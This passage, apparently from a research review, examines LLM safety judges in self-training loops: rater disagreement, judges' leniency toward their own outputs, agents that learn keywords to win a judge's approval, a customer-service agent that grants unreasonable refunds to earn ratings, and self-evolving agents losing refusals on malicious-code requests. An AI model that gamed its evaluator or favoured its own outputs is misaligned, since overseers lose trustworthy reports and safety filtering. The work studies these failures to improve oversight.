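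These 20 answers are also hard to find afterward. They make up about 0.2% of the 9,425 answers the judge accepted, so a person who reads 500 accepted answers at random has about a one in three chance of seeing none of them. Researchers therefore tend to test safety judges on prompts that are likely to provoke unsafe answers, to get enough failures to count. But rare labels lower kappa even when a judge's error rates stay the same, so a kappa from such a test doesn't apply to ordinary training data.

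### Whose labels the judge has to match

People often disagree about whether an answer is unsafe. *DICES Dataset* (2023) makes it possible to measure this disagreement by collecting safety ratings of chatbot conversations from large groups of people. Its two parts have 1,802,600 and 731,850 ratings for a total of 1,340 conversations, or almost 1,900 ratings per conversation, counting each safety question separately. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the raters are demographically balanced, and the ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy.

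Few developers could collect that many ratings for their own data. With only one to three raters per answer, the human label depends on who the raters are and how the developer combines their votes. In an invented example, 30% of one group and 60% of another would call an answer unsafe. The table shows how likely that answer is to get the label "unsafe".

| Rule for the label | Raters from the 30% group | Raters from the 60% group |
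|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 30% | 60% |
| Majority of three raters | 22% | 65% |
| One objection among three is enough | 66% | 94% |

A judge that passes this answer would match the human label 78% of the time if the developer took a majority vote among raters from the 30% group. The same verdict would match only 6% of the time if the developer hired raters from the 60% group and let a single objection fail the answer.

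Collecting more ratings can correct for a careless rater, but it can't resolve a disagreement between two groups that hold different views. A judge that agrees with one group has to disagree with the other, and the developer must decide which one the judge should follow. *DICES Dataset* states that it is still hard to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

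### One judge and two raters

Rater choice also affected the results of *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in May. It tests chatbots for behaviour that could make users emotionally dependent on them, such as flattery, claims to have feelings, or offers to replace human company. A third of its 969 opening messages come from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest are other real messages that LLMs rewrote. Each of its 3,147 checks pairs a message with a rule that a reply might break. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies of 26 models, including its own.

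To validate the judge, six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each reply. The judge agreed with them almost as often as they agreed with each other. It matched their labels in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the two people agreed on 88.9% of replies (kappa 0.76).

The result was less stable for individual raters. On one set of 30 replies, the judge's kappa was 0.77 with one rater and 0.43 with the other. The published percentages imply that the two raters disagreed on four replies and that the judge agreed with the same rater on all four. A developer who had hired only one of them would have thought the judge good or mediocre depending on which rater they hired.

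The two raters agreed on 80 of the 90 replies, and the judge contradicted both of them on seven of those 80. These seven are clearer mistakes than any on the replies the raters disputed, because they count as errors whichever rater the judge is compared with.

Huang and colleagues then sampled 180 more replies, 20 for each of nine rules. The judge's kappa with people was 0.65, and the kappa between people was 0.73. This second sample had a different mix of rules, and people also agreed with each other slightly less, so the lower figures are not evidence of judge drift.

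The judge's accuracy varied widely between rules. It matched the raters in 97.5% of comparisons about invented personal details, such as a chatbot's claim to have a home or a hobby. On flattery it matched them in only 70%, although the two raters agreed with each other on 90% of those replies. Twenty replies per rule leave a wide margin of error, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on flattery, at 65% each. Huang and colleagues point out that models trained on people's preferences can learn to flatter because flattery gets good ratings. In a training loop, a judge that can't identify excessive praise would do little to prevent this.

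Two features of the design probably made the test easier for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers revised the wording of the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, so other judges had to apply rules worded to suit Claude. Claude also helped select the checks, because a rule applied to a message only if Claude had found a reply that broke it. Violations that Claude consistently overlooked therefore had little chance of entering the benchmark.

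The researchers also tested whether Claude favoured models from its own company, by having GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the same replies. Claude was more lenient than GPT-5.4 towards every model, but the gap was 5.6 percentage points larger for Anthropic's models than for the others. Compared with Gemini, the extra leniency was 4.3 points. Much of this was not specific to Anthropic, because Claude showed similar extra leniency towards other companies' models with few violations. After allowing for that, a gap of about 4 points remained between Claude and GPT-5.4 on the Claude Opus models. All three judges ranked the 26 models in nearly the same order.

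### Leniency towards the judge's own answers

The benchmark *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., June 2026) measured leniency more directly. LLMs generated its 500 prompts about risks to children, and specialists reviewed those in the relevant categories. In some prompts, a child confides in a chatbot or becomes attached to it. In others, someone asks for help that could be used to manipulate or track a child. A response fails if it gives harmful help, reinforces an unhealthy attachment, or doesn't direct a child to other people when it should.

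Many failures were easy to mistake for refusals. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it could not use the Wi-Fi networks visible in a photo to work out where it came from, then explained how the user could. A judge that looked only for a refusal would approve this response for training.

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored the responses from 1 (safe) to 5 (severe). To find out whether they went easier on their own responses, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,489 decisions, each by one judge about one response:

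log-odds of "unacceptable" = constant + β (if judge and response come from the same family) + adjustment for the model that wrote the response + adjustment for the judge

The adjustments account for differences in safety between models and in strictness between judges, so β shows how differently a judge treats its own family. The regression covers responses from five models, including the three judges. Every same-family case was therefore a model judging its own response, so β measures self-preference bias, not preference for related models.

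The estimate of β was −0.350, which means the odds of a judge rejecting a response were about 30% lower if it had written the response itself. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues give no confidence interval, but their p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.46 to −0.24. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because three judges scored the same responses and a standard logistic regression treats their decisions as independent.

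In the example at the start of this section, the judge caught 80 of 100 unsafe answers. If it caught other models' unsafe answers at that rate and its odds of catching its own were 30% lower, it would catch about 74 of 100 of its own, and 26 would enter the training data instead of 20. This calculation assumes that the leniency is a mistake. The regression cannot establish that, because it compares the judges only with each other and not with human labels. If the other two judges were too strict, the lenient one could be closer to human raters.

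The bias hardly affected the ranking of the models because the differences between them were much larger. After adjusting for the bias, the log-odds of an unacceptable response were 0.92 higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Claude Opus 4.6, and 1.83 higher for GPT-5.4 than for Claude. Claude's failure rate on the benchmark was 7.0%. Removing a bias of 0.35 log-odds would raise it to about 10%, far below Gemini's 31.9% and GPT-5.4's 58.0%. The order of Gemini, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 is less certain because their failure rates were within two percentage points of each other.

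A stable ranking helps someone choose between models, but it is less reassuring to a developer filtering one model's answers for training, because the bias changes how many unsafe answers pass the filter. Other experiments have found that models also judge actions more leniently when the actions are presented as their own.

### How closely the panel matched parents

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues calculated the benchmark's final scores as a weighted average of the three judges' scores, with 70% of the weight on Claude Opus 4.6, 25% on GPT-5.4 and 5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A response with an average of 1.7 or more fails as unacceptable. A score of 2 from Claude is enough to fail a response even if both other judges give it a 1. When Claude gives a 1, the response fails only if GPT-5.4 gives it at least a 4, or if GPT-5.4 gives it a 3 and Gemini a 5. Claude's score therefore largely determines the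 result, including for its own responses.

The researchers compared the panel with human labels on 1,021 responses. Thirty parents supplied the labels for most types of risk, and a clinical psychologist labelled responses about mental health. The panel's kappa with the human labels was 0.55. A second parent relabelled the responses to 30 of the prompts and agreed with the original parent 78.0% of the time, a kappa of 0.525.

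The panel seems to agree with parents as well as another parent would, but the comparison favours the panel. The researchers chose its weights and pass mark by trying alternatives on the human-labelled set and keeping the combination that agreed best. They also showed each judge four similar responses with human labels before it scored a new one. Without those examples, and with a simple majority vote at a pass mark of 3, the kappa was only 0.36. The higher figure therefore comes from a panel already adjusted using human labels, and a self-judge without such help might do worse.

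Kappa was low even between people because parents judged the same responses differently. In one case, a user insisted that the chatbot loved them and said they had nobody else. GPT-5.4 replied that it had no feelings in the human sense, urged the user to contact real people and gave a crisis number, but also offered to keep talking about the user's drawings. One parent accepted this reply and another rejected it. When parents compared two responses to the same prompt, they gave different verdicts on 29.2% of pairs and preferred opposite responses on 17.5%.

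Good agreement on this benchmark would also not be enough to make the panel a safe source of rewards. When the researchers had a dummy model answer every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, the panel accepted 99.9% of its replies. Those judgments are correct here, because every prompt calls for a refusal or a redirection. But a policy trained only on this panel's rewards could learn to refuse everything, much as the chatbot in Anthropic's Constitutional AI work became too harsh. A developer would notice this only if both the training and the human checks included harmless requests.

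### Safety after self-training

A policy can become less safe even if its training data contains no unsafe answers. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied AI systems that change with experience by retraining their own model, storing memories, building tools or reorganizing how they work.

To study retraining, the researchers examined models from Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks and then solves them. A program checks the solutions by running the code, so the rewards involve no LLM judge and no safety rating. The researchers gave the models harmful requests before and after this training, and separate safety classifiers and LLMs judged the answers. Every model became less safe. In two 7-billion-parameter models tested every 10 steps, the share of safe answers drifted downward over 200 steps of training.

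Shao and colleagues report that safety fell even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A filter that agreed with people on every item would have passed such data, so checking a judge's agreement with people cannot replace testing the trained model. Extra safety training afterward raised the share of safe answers in one 7-billion-parameter model from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The researchers suspect that current models' safety training is shallow and easily eroded. They also cite earlier evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safety, so the loss may not be specific to self-training.

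Another of their experiments comes closer to self-judging, although it did not change the model's weights. An automatic procedure reorganized how Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote code, keeping changes that improved its results on ordinary programming problems. In the final version, the model wrote three solutions and then selected the best. The system's refusal rate on 160 requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% before the reorganization to 5.6% afterward.

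The selection step helps explain the fall. In the case the researchers describe, the model chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message saying it had. The chosen program was more complete, which makes it better by ordinary coding standards, but here also made it more dangerous. If the model had refused independently on each of the three attempts at the original rate, it would have refused on all three 4.8% of the time. A selector that never chose a refusal when it had an alternative would therefore produce a refusal rate of 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. This comparison is rough, because three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent.

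When the researchers added an instruction to consider safety during selection, the refusal rate rose to 13.1%. A self-judge that picks the most helpful or complete answer could therefore approve too many harmful ones, and such an instruction may correct only a small part of the problem.

Stored memories had similar effects. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of solving software problems and summarizing what had worked. With those summaries in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. Instructing it to treat the memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

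An agent's behaviour can also worsen suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer service exchanges, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until it declined at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. Each check used only ten test queries, so the exact pattern may not repeat. But the result suggests that a developer who checks a loop only occasionally could miss when it goes wrong.

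### What each study checked

In some of the memory tests, a person judged the responses alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both this study and *EUDAIMONIA*, however, researchers compared human judgments with those of outside evaluators, whose verdicts measured the models' safety and did not select any training data. Human agreement with such an evaluator makes the safety scores more believable, but it doesn't show whether a model that judges its own training data would keep agreeing with people as its verdicts shaped its training.

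J-Zero tested a changing judge on safety comparisons over ten rounds, but the judge's score started close to the maximum. The table compares these studies. "Rounds" is the number of passes over which the judge, the model or its memory changed.

| Study | Judge | Relation to the judged model | Human reference | Result | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, single judges | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | The same model or an unrelated one | None in the regression | 30% lower odds of rejecting its own response | One |
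| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, panel | Weighted average of the same three | Three of the seven tested models were also judges | Parents and a psychologist, 1,021 responses | Kappa 0.55, compared with 0.525 between parents | One |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Itself, other Claude models and other companies' models | Two people per reply, 90 and then 180 replies | Kappa 0.71 and 0.65, compared with 0.76 and 0.73 between people | One |
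| Shao and colleagues, self-training | Safety classifiers and outside LLMs | Outside evaluators with no role in training | Not a test of the judge over rounds | Safety fell in every model | Up to 200 training steps |
| Shao and colleagues, memory | Outside LLMs | Outside evaluators with no role in what the agent stored | A person alongside the LLM judge in some tests | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% in the coding agent | 3 for the coding agent, 100 for customer service |
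| J-Zero | A separate reward model, updated during training | Trained alongside the policy, with its own weights | Fixed benchmark labels | Safety accuracy 98.69% before and 98.79% after | 10 |

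## Trials of methods for correcting a judge with human ratings

When a judge disagrees with people, a developer can use human ratings to rewrite the judge's instructions, train it, or correct the statistics computed from its verdicts. Mixed-family panels and the ensemble rewards that Tan and colleagues tested may remove some errors without human ratings, but they can't show whether the remaining verdicts match human ones. Researchers have tried these uses of human ratings outside self-judging loops that train a model's weights, so the results don't show how well a correction holds up while a policy trains on the corrected verdicts.

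### New instructions for changing material

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested whether new instructions could restore a judge's agreement with people after the material changed. They used conversations between shoppers and chatbots from FairBotBench, a German and English collection with human ratings of bias, toxicity and personalization on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge scored 500 chatbot turns one after another, and the average of the human ratings became available after each turn. After item 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-rated and low-rated turns. The judge's weights stayed frozen.

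At six scheduled points, the procedure revised the judge's instructions using the ratings seen so far. The researchers compared five methods, alone and in combination:

- GEPA has an LLM read the judge's mistakes and propose new wording. It keeps several versions that do well on different items.
- SIMBA adds a rule or changes the worked examples at each step.
- Rubric Synthesis has an LLM write twelve new scoring rubrics and keeps the best of those and the current one.
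- Simulated annealing and the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) leave the wording alone and search for the best set of human-rated examples to show the judge.

The table gives the median distance between the judge's score and the average human rating for some of these methods on one type of stream. S, M and L stand for small, medium and large versions of a method.

| Judge and method | Items 164–214, before the shift | Items 215–265, just after | Items 266–417, after one update | Items 418–500, after two |
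|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, Rubric Synthesis (M) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA (S) then TPE (S) | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, SIMBA (S) then Rubric Synthesis (M) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4, Rubric Synthesis (L) | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA (M) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4, TPE (L) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

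With Gemma 4, the large version of Rubric Synthesis had the lowest error before the shift and the highest just after it, when it did 11% worse than the original instructions. Choosing examples with TPE gave mediocre but steady results. Across all three types of stream, every method the researchers kept for this test again beat the original instructions by the end, though most by less than before the shift.

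The revisions seem to have caused much of the drift. Judging by the published medians, GPT-5.4-nano with its original instructions had an error of 0.8 to 0.9 before the shift and about 0.6 just after it. The new mix was therefore easier for the unrevised judge but harder for a judge whose instructions had adapted to the old mix. Kleinkop and colleagues consider such specialization a plausible explanation but don't claim to have proved it. A judge can specialize by learning which scores have been common lately and staying close to them. This lowers its average error without making it better at telling good answers from bad ones.

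Updating the instructions sooner reduced the error in a smaller test, where the procedure revised them whenever the average error over the last 20 items reached 0.4. The overall error was 0.47 with Rubric Synthesis and 0.49 with GEPA, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 on the fixed schedule. But this rule needs an immediate human rating for every turn, which a developer who uses a judge to save on ratings won't have. Using more computation didn't reliably help. In the first comparison of methods, the large version of SIMBA used 26.3 million tokens with Gemma 4, compared with about 18.7 million for the medium version, but didn't lower the error.

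### Six rounds on a code-quality judge

A judge specialized to a fixed set of material can also look better than it is. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes six rounds of rewriting the instructions for a judge that rated the code quality of 54 software directories from 1 to 5. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the directories. A model tuned to come within an average of 0.3 points of the engineers' scores had labelled the other 39. For most of the directories, the results therefore measure the judge's agreement with another model.

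| Round | Change to the instructions | Exact matches | Matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions in interface code | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
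| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better-worded criteria produced no measurable improvement. Wahi attributes the gain in round 6 to having the judge give its reasons before its score, because a judge that scores first will then write reasons to justify the score. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The gain over round 5 is five directories, which would have a p-value of 0.06 even if no directory had changed from a match to a mismatch. The gain over the original rubric is only three directories. Reasoning first may also have a drawback, since it made the judge's probabilities too extreme in Anthropic's Constitutional AI work.

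The judge matched the engineers on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning (80%). With the same instructions, it matched the labels on 28 of all 54 directories. If the 54 include those 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, which is likely when someone repeatedly revises instructions against 15 items. But engineers labelled the 15 and a model labelled the 39, so some of the gap may come from that model's errors. Having engineers score a sample of the 39 would separate the two causes.

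A judge's measured error can fall even when the judge stops working, as happened in an early prototype. An automatic optimizer replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning scores in the required format. The software filled in a 3 for every missing score. The typical human score was closer to 3 than to the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer selected the broken instructions as the best version.

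In a separate trial on compliance documents, Wahi left the judge unchanged and had an optimizer rewrite the instructions of the agent under evaluation. The judge compared the agent's reasons with a human reviewer's, and the optimizer found keywords that made the judge more likely to pass an answer. Once the agent put those keywords in every answer, its pass rate on reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision in finding defects stayed the same. The pass rates are rough, because the suites were small and the two percentages can't come from the same number of cases (23.1% fits 3 out of 13, but 80.0% doesn't fit any number out of 13). This trial resembles a self-judging loop more closely than the calibration rounds do, because the agent's outputs adapted to the judge.

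An optimizer can also make harmful changes if a software error corrupts the human labels. In another of Wahi's loops, a processing error changed some reviewers' findings from violation to compliance. The agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, but its reports counted as mistakes under the corrupted labels, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

### Training the judge on human ratings

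Human ratings can also train a judge directly. Soft-prompt tuning adds a short sequence of trainable vectors, called virtual tokens, in front of the judge's written instructions. The model processes them like words, but they don't correspond to any word in its vocabulary. Training changes only these vectors and leaves the rest of the model frozen. For a judge the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 32 virtual tokens amount to about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with the model's eight billion weights.

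Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained such vectors for four small open-weight judges on the English part of FairBotBench. They used 9,615 human-rated turns for training and 1,941 for testing. With the vectors, every judge agreed more closely with human raters on all three qualities (bias, toxicity and personalization) than it did when given a short written rubric alone.

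Some gains were very large because the judges started out so badly. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B began with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.54, partly because it reversed the scale. Reversing its scores would have raised alpha to 0.39. Giving it the human raters' full guideline raised alpha to 0.64 without any training. With the short rubric and trained vectors, alpha was about 0.75. The full guideline is therefore worth trying first, although it helped less consistently on bias and personalization.

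The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B also agreed with people more closely on all three qualities than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did. That comparison favours the tuned model, because the two OpenAI models had only the short rubric and no training on the ratings. The researchers also trained each judge from two starting points and reported whichever did better on the test set.

Three people rated every turn, so the training set took about 29,000 individual ratings for each quality. The experiment used all of them, so it doesn't show how many were needed. The training and test sets also had nearly the same distribution of scores. Janusko and colleagues also tested the toxicity judges on different material, using 940 texts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech collection. Tuning still helped there, but Llama 3.1 8B reached an alpha of only 0.41, and the best judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, reached 0.62.

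This method would be less reliable in a self-judging loop than on a new test set, because the vectors are fitted to one set of weights and a judge that shares weights with the policy changes every round. The developer would have to recheck the vectors after each update, and perhaps retrain them. If the judge were frozen, the vectors would work as before, but the policy could learn to exploit any errors they left uncorrected.

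### Correcting the pass rate

If a developer only needs to know how good a round's outputs are on average, the judge doesn't have to change. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of the same name, developed for scientific data, that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements. The method uses the measurements to estimate the predictions' average error, then subtracts that error.

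Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs. People rate another 500 outputs, drawn at random from the same round. The judge passes 91% of those and people pass 84%, so the judge's pass rate is 7 percentage points too high.

corrected pass rate = 90% − (91% − 84%) = 83%

The uncertainty comes from both sets of items:

standard error = √(variance of (judge − human) / 500 + variance of the judge's verdicts / 10,000)

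Suppose the 7-point difference consists of 40 outputs that only the judge passed and 5 that only people passed. The variance of the difference is 45/500 − 0.07², or 0.085, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then 1.3 percentage points. The 500 human ratings alone would give an estimate of 84% with a standard error of 1.6 points. Combining them with the judge's verdicts gives about the same precision as 750 human ratings alone.

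The gain depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual items, not on the size of the average error. If the judge had passed 55 outputs that people failed, and people had passed 20 that the judge failed, the judge's pass rate would still be 7 points too high, but the standard error would be 1.7 points, larger than without the judge. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate less with the human ones. In the original example, it would make the estimate from 500 human ratings about as precise as one from 800 human ratings without the judge.

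*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses the judge's error rates to calculate the estimate. In the example, the judge passes 90% of all outputs, including 98.8% of those that people accept and 50% of those they reject. A simple correction based on these rates puts the share that people accept at (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.988 − 0.50), or 82%. This correction can mislead if the judge is much less accurate on some kinds of output than on others, so one version of the method estimates the error rates separately for each kind.

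### How many human ratings a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. For pass or fail verdicts, the most that any unbiased method can multiply the value of a random sample of human ratings is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. They then showed that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the policy's outputs are good. Under that condition, a judge can at best halve the number of human ratings needed, however many verdicts it returns.

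In the example, the condition doesn't hold because the judge agrees with people on 91% of outputs and people accept only 84%. An extension of the theorem covers judges that make fewer mistakes than the policy. It would allow a factor of up to 3.6 here, but the actual correlation limits the factor to about 1.6. If the judge's agreement stayed the same, the condition would hold once people accepted at least 91% of outputs. A judge can therefore save fewer ratings as its policy improves.

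The savings in human ratings can shrink quickly, as in the earlier invented example of rare unsafe outputs. In round 1, when 10% of outputs were unsafe and the judge caught 80% of those, its verdicts could have made each human rating as informative as up to 2.5 ratings alone. By round 3, when 2% were unsafe and the judge caught 40% of those, the maximum was 1.2. Even if the judge's error rates had stayed at their round 1 levels, the maximum would have fallen to 1.5 because unsafe outputs had become rare.

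High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of human ratings needed. If people accept 90% of outputs and a judge passes a random 90%, the two agree 82% of the time and the judge's average error is zero. But its verdicts are useless for estimating quality, because they contain no information about which outputs people would accept.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the maximum factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the chat questions of MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, it stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat. The limit of 2 may not apply when judging a task is much easier than doing it, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialized judge. Sampling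 different kinds of output separately may also raise the factor somewhat, but even then, a judge rarely more than halved the number of human ratings needed to evaluate the strongest models.

### Choosing individual training examples

A developer can use a corrected pass rate to decide whether to continue training or return to an earlier version of the model, but not to choose which outputs to train on. In the example, people rejected 40 of the 455 rated outputs that the judge passed. At that rate, about 790 of the 9,000 outputs it passed in the larger set are bad, and they stay in the training data even after the correction lowers the estimated pass rate from 90% to 83%.

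Subtracting the judge's average error from every score doesn't help much either. The ranking stays the same, so pairing the best and worst answers gives the same pairs as before. If answers must reach a pass mark, the correction removes some bad ones, but also good ones that scored just as low. A separate correction for each style could stop a style the judge favours from spreading, but it couldn't identify the better answers within a style.

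To change the selection, a developer has to rate individual training examples or improve the judge's ability to tell good examples from bad ones. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen outputs from the 9,000 would remove about 88 of the 790 bad ones. In Tan and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, correcting only some of the mistaken approvals helped, but the experiment used an answer key to find them. Without one, people would have to read many good outputs to find the bad ones.

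### Fresh reference items in every round

The correction is valid only if the rated items resemble the unrated ones, but training changes the outputs. Suppose the judge passes 95% of outputs in the next round. A developer who reuses the old 7-point correction would report that quality has risen from 83% to 88%. But if people rated a fresh sample and passed only 82%, the judge's error would have grown to about 13 points, and quality would have fallen slightly.

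The error can also change in the other direction. Dorner and colleagues proved that on questions with two possible answers, a judge that grades by its own answers will rank better models in exactly the reverse order if they all correctly answer every question the judge does. This happens because the judge marks a model's correct answer as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. A policy that overtakes its frozen judge could therefore seem to get worse as it improves. Dorner and colleagues conclude that developers have to estimate a judge's average error again for each model instead of assuming it stays the same.

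The fresh items should be a random sample of the round's outputs, taken before the judge selects among them, because a sample of accepted outputs would miss good ones that the judge rejected. They should also be separate from the items used to rewrite or train the judge. Otherwise the check may overstate agreement, as probably happened with the 15 tuning directories. At 500 ratings per round, checking alone would take 2,500 human ratings over five rounds.
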